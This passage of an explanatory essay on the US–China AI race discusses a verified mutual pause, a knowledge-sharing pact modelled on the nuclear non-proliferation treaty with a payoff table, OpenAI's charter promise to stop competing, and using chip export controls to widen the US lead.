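China's suspicions make this choice important. Global Times, as quoted by Alberto, also attacked Amodei's September essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". A freeze that kept China in second place would fit that description, but a rule that China helped to write, with the same inspections in both countries, would be harder to dismiss. Semafor notes that China's top diplomat has said Beijing is speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation, so China seems to want to help write the rules, though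 perhaps not the kind discussed here.

Plan A also calls for all AI research to be public. That would help each country check on the other and discourage secret capabilities work, but the leader would give up more, because it has more secrets worth learning. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States has better reason to publish its research as part of a deal than to do so alone, and that it would lose less by publishing if China would steal the secrets anyway.

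During a long pause, both countries would keep accumulating chips that they weren't using for frontier research, so either could start a very fast sprint if the agreement collapsed. To deter this, the group proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Inspectors would also have to look for data centres outside the agreement. If the two countries had time to prepare, they could modify their data centres to run existing models but not train new ones. Otherwise, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

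Semafor's writer compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but that is far from a pause. The AI Futures Project accepts that an agreement may not be possible for now and argues for starting at home. China might do the same because it wants safe AI too, and inspectors would gain experience they could later use abroad.

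### Pacts that give the follower something

A follower may refuse to stop unless it gets something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a bargain modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to develop them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, although alliances also help explain why the others haven't.

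In the AI version, the follower gives up research towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that would end the race. Each time the leader makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the follower an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, the deal ends and both race. The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology.

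In the model, whether the pact holds depends on how many discoveries separate the players. In the main example, each period of research reduces a player's payoff by 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. It also risks an accident, with an expected loss of 0.25 for each side. A discovery is permanently worth 0.9 per period, which the two players split if both have it. Losing the race reduces a player's payoff by 4 per period.

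Here the follower would keep researching even with no hope of winning. Making a discovery the leader already has brings the follower 0.45 per period, or 8.55 in total after discounting later periods. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.4, well above the follower's research cost of 1.25. So the leader can't expect the follower to give up, and has to offer a deal or accept a race.

| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Follower | Result |
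|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would keep the pact | Breaks it, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Race |
| 2 | Keeps the pact | Keeps the pact | No race |
| 3 or more | Breaks it, because it will probably win anyway | Would keep the pact | Race |

A long lead prevents a race when ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a follower that is far enough behind either stops by itself or accepts a pact. If those discoveries are worth too much, the pact won't hold, whatever the size of the lead.

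The leader can't simply pay the follower to stop. If it pays a lump sum, the follower can take the money and keep racing. If it pays every year, it will stop paying once the follower is too far behind to be a threat, and the follower knows this from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the follower strong enough to resume the race. The pact can also survive imperfect monitoring, because a little secret research by the follower does the leader little harm, and large-scale research would need staff and equipment that are hard to hide.

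This is hard to apply to AI because the technology the follower gives up is difficult to separate from the technology it receives. Inspectors can measure whether a uranium enrichment plant is making fuel or weapons material, but a better method for training AI may help both with medicine and with building a dangerous system. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. If the United States gave China everything more than seven months old, China would stay about seven months behind without racing. But China already gets some of this research by drafting, so the offer would be worth more if the United States first stopped distillation and theft.

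### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A follower could also stop competing and help the leader. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do this if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The details would depend on the case, but the charter said the promise might apply once the other project had a better than even chance of succeeding within two years.

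For a leader with a close follower, such a promise could help more than any of the rules above. If B stopped and helped A, A's nearest rival would be C, seven months behind. A could then accept a two-month safety cost and still lead by five months, whereas today the same cost would put it behind B.

OpenAI has apparently never acted on the promise, and it is unclear how far the company still considers itself bound. OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is close enough to success and careful enough to deserve help, and it has strong reasons to decide that none is. As Rodriguez points out, a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to competitors. OpenAI did hold back its largest training run in the summer of 2026, but it released Astra after outside testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

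A promise like this would be more credible with an outside judge and a measurable trigger. The companies would also need to agree beforehand on what happens to the follower's staff, chips and investors. Competition authorities might object, since the market's two strongest companies would in effect be merging.

### Widening the lead first

Export controls on chips can give the leaders more time without the follower's consent. Suppose C is a Chinese company and controls slow it by 20%. It then needs 8.75 months instead of seven to reach A's present capability. If A and B accept a two-month delay, C ends up 6.75 months behind A, almost as far as before, provided that the controls take effect quickly and C doesn't find other chips.

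Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. Fist and colleagues favour a longer lead because it gives the United States more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that ways to get further ahead include pushing American AI forward, even through recursive self-improvement. But doing that uses up the time a longer lead is meant to provide.

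In Stafford and Trager's model, whether a longer lead helps or harms negotiations depends on how much ordinary AI progress is worth to the follower. If it is worth little, a long lead makes the follower more willing to stop. If it is valuable, the follower keeps going regardless, and a leader that is too far ahead may no longer see a reason to share anything. The second case seems closer to the present race, because AI is already valuable enough that several companies well behind the frontier keep investing in it. Controls could then prevent the agreement they were supposed to help the United States reach.

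Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead is enough. Congress could answer this by writing the number into law in advance. For example, the waiting period might start at 60 days and rise to 90 once independent tests show an American lead of more than nine months. China would know what the controls were for, and American companies could no longer argue that the lead was still too short.
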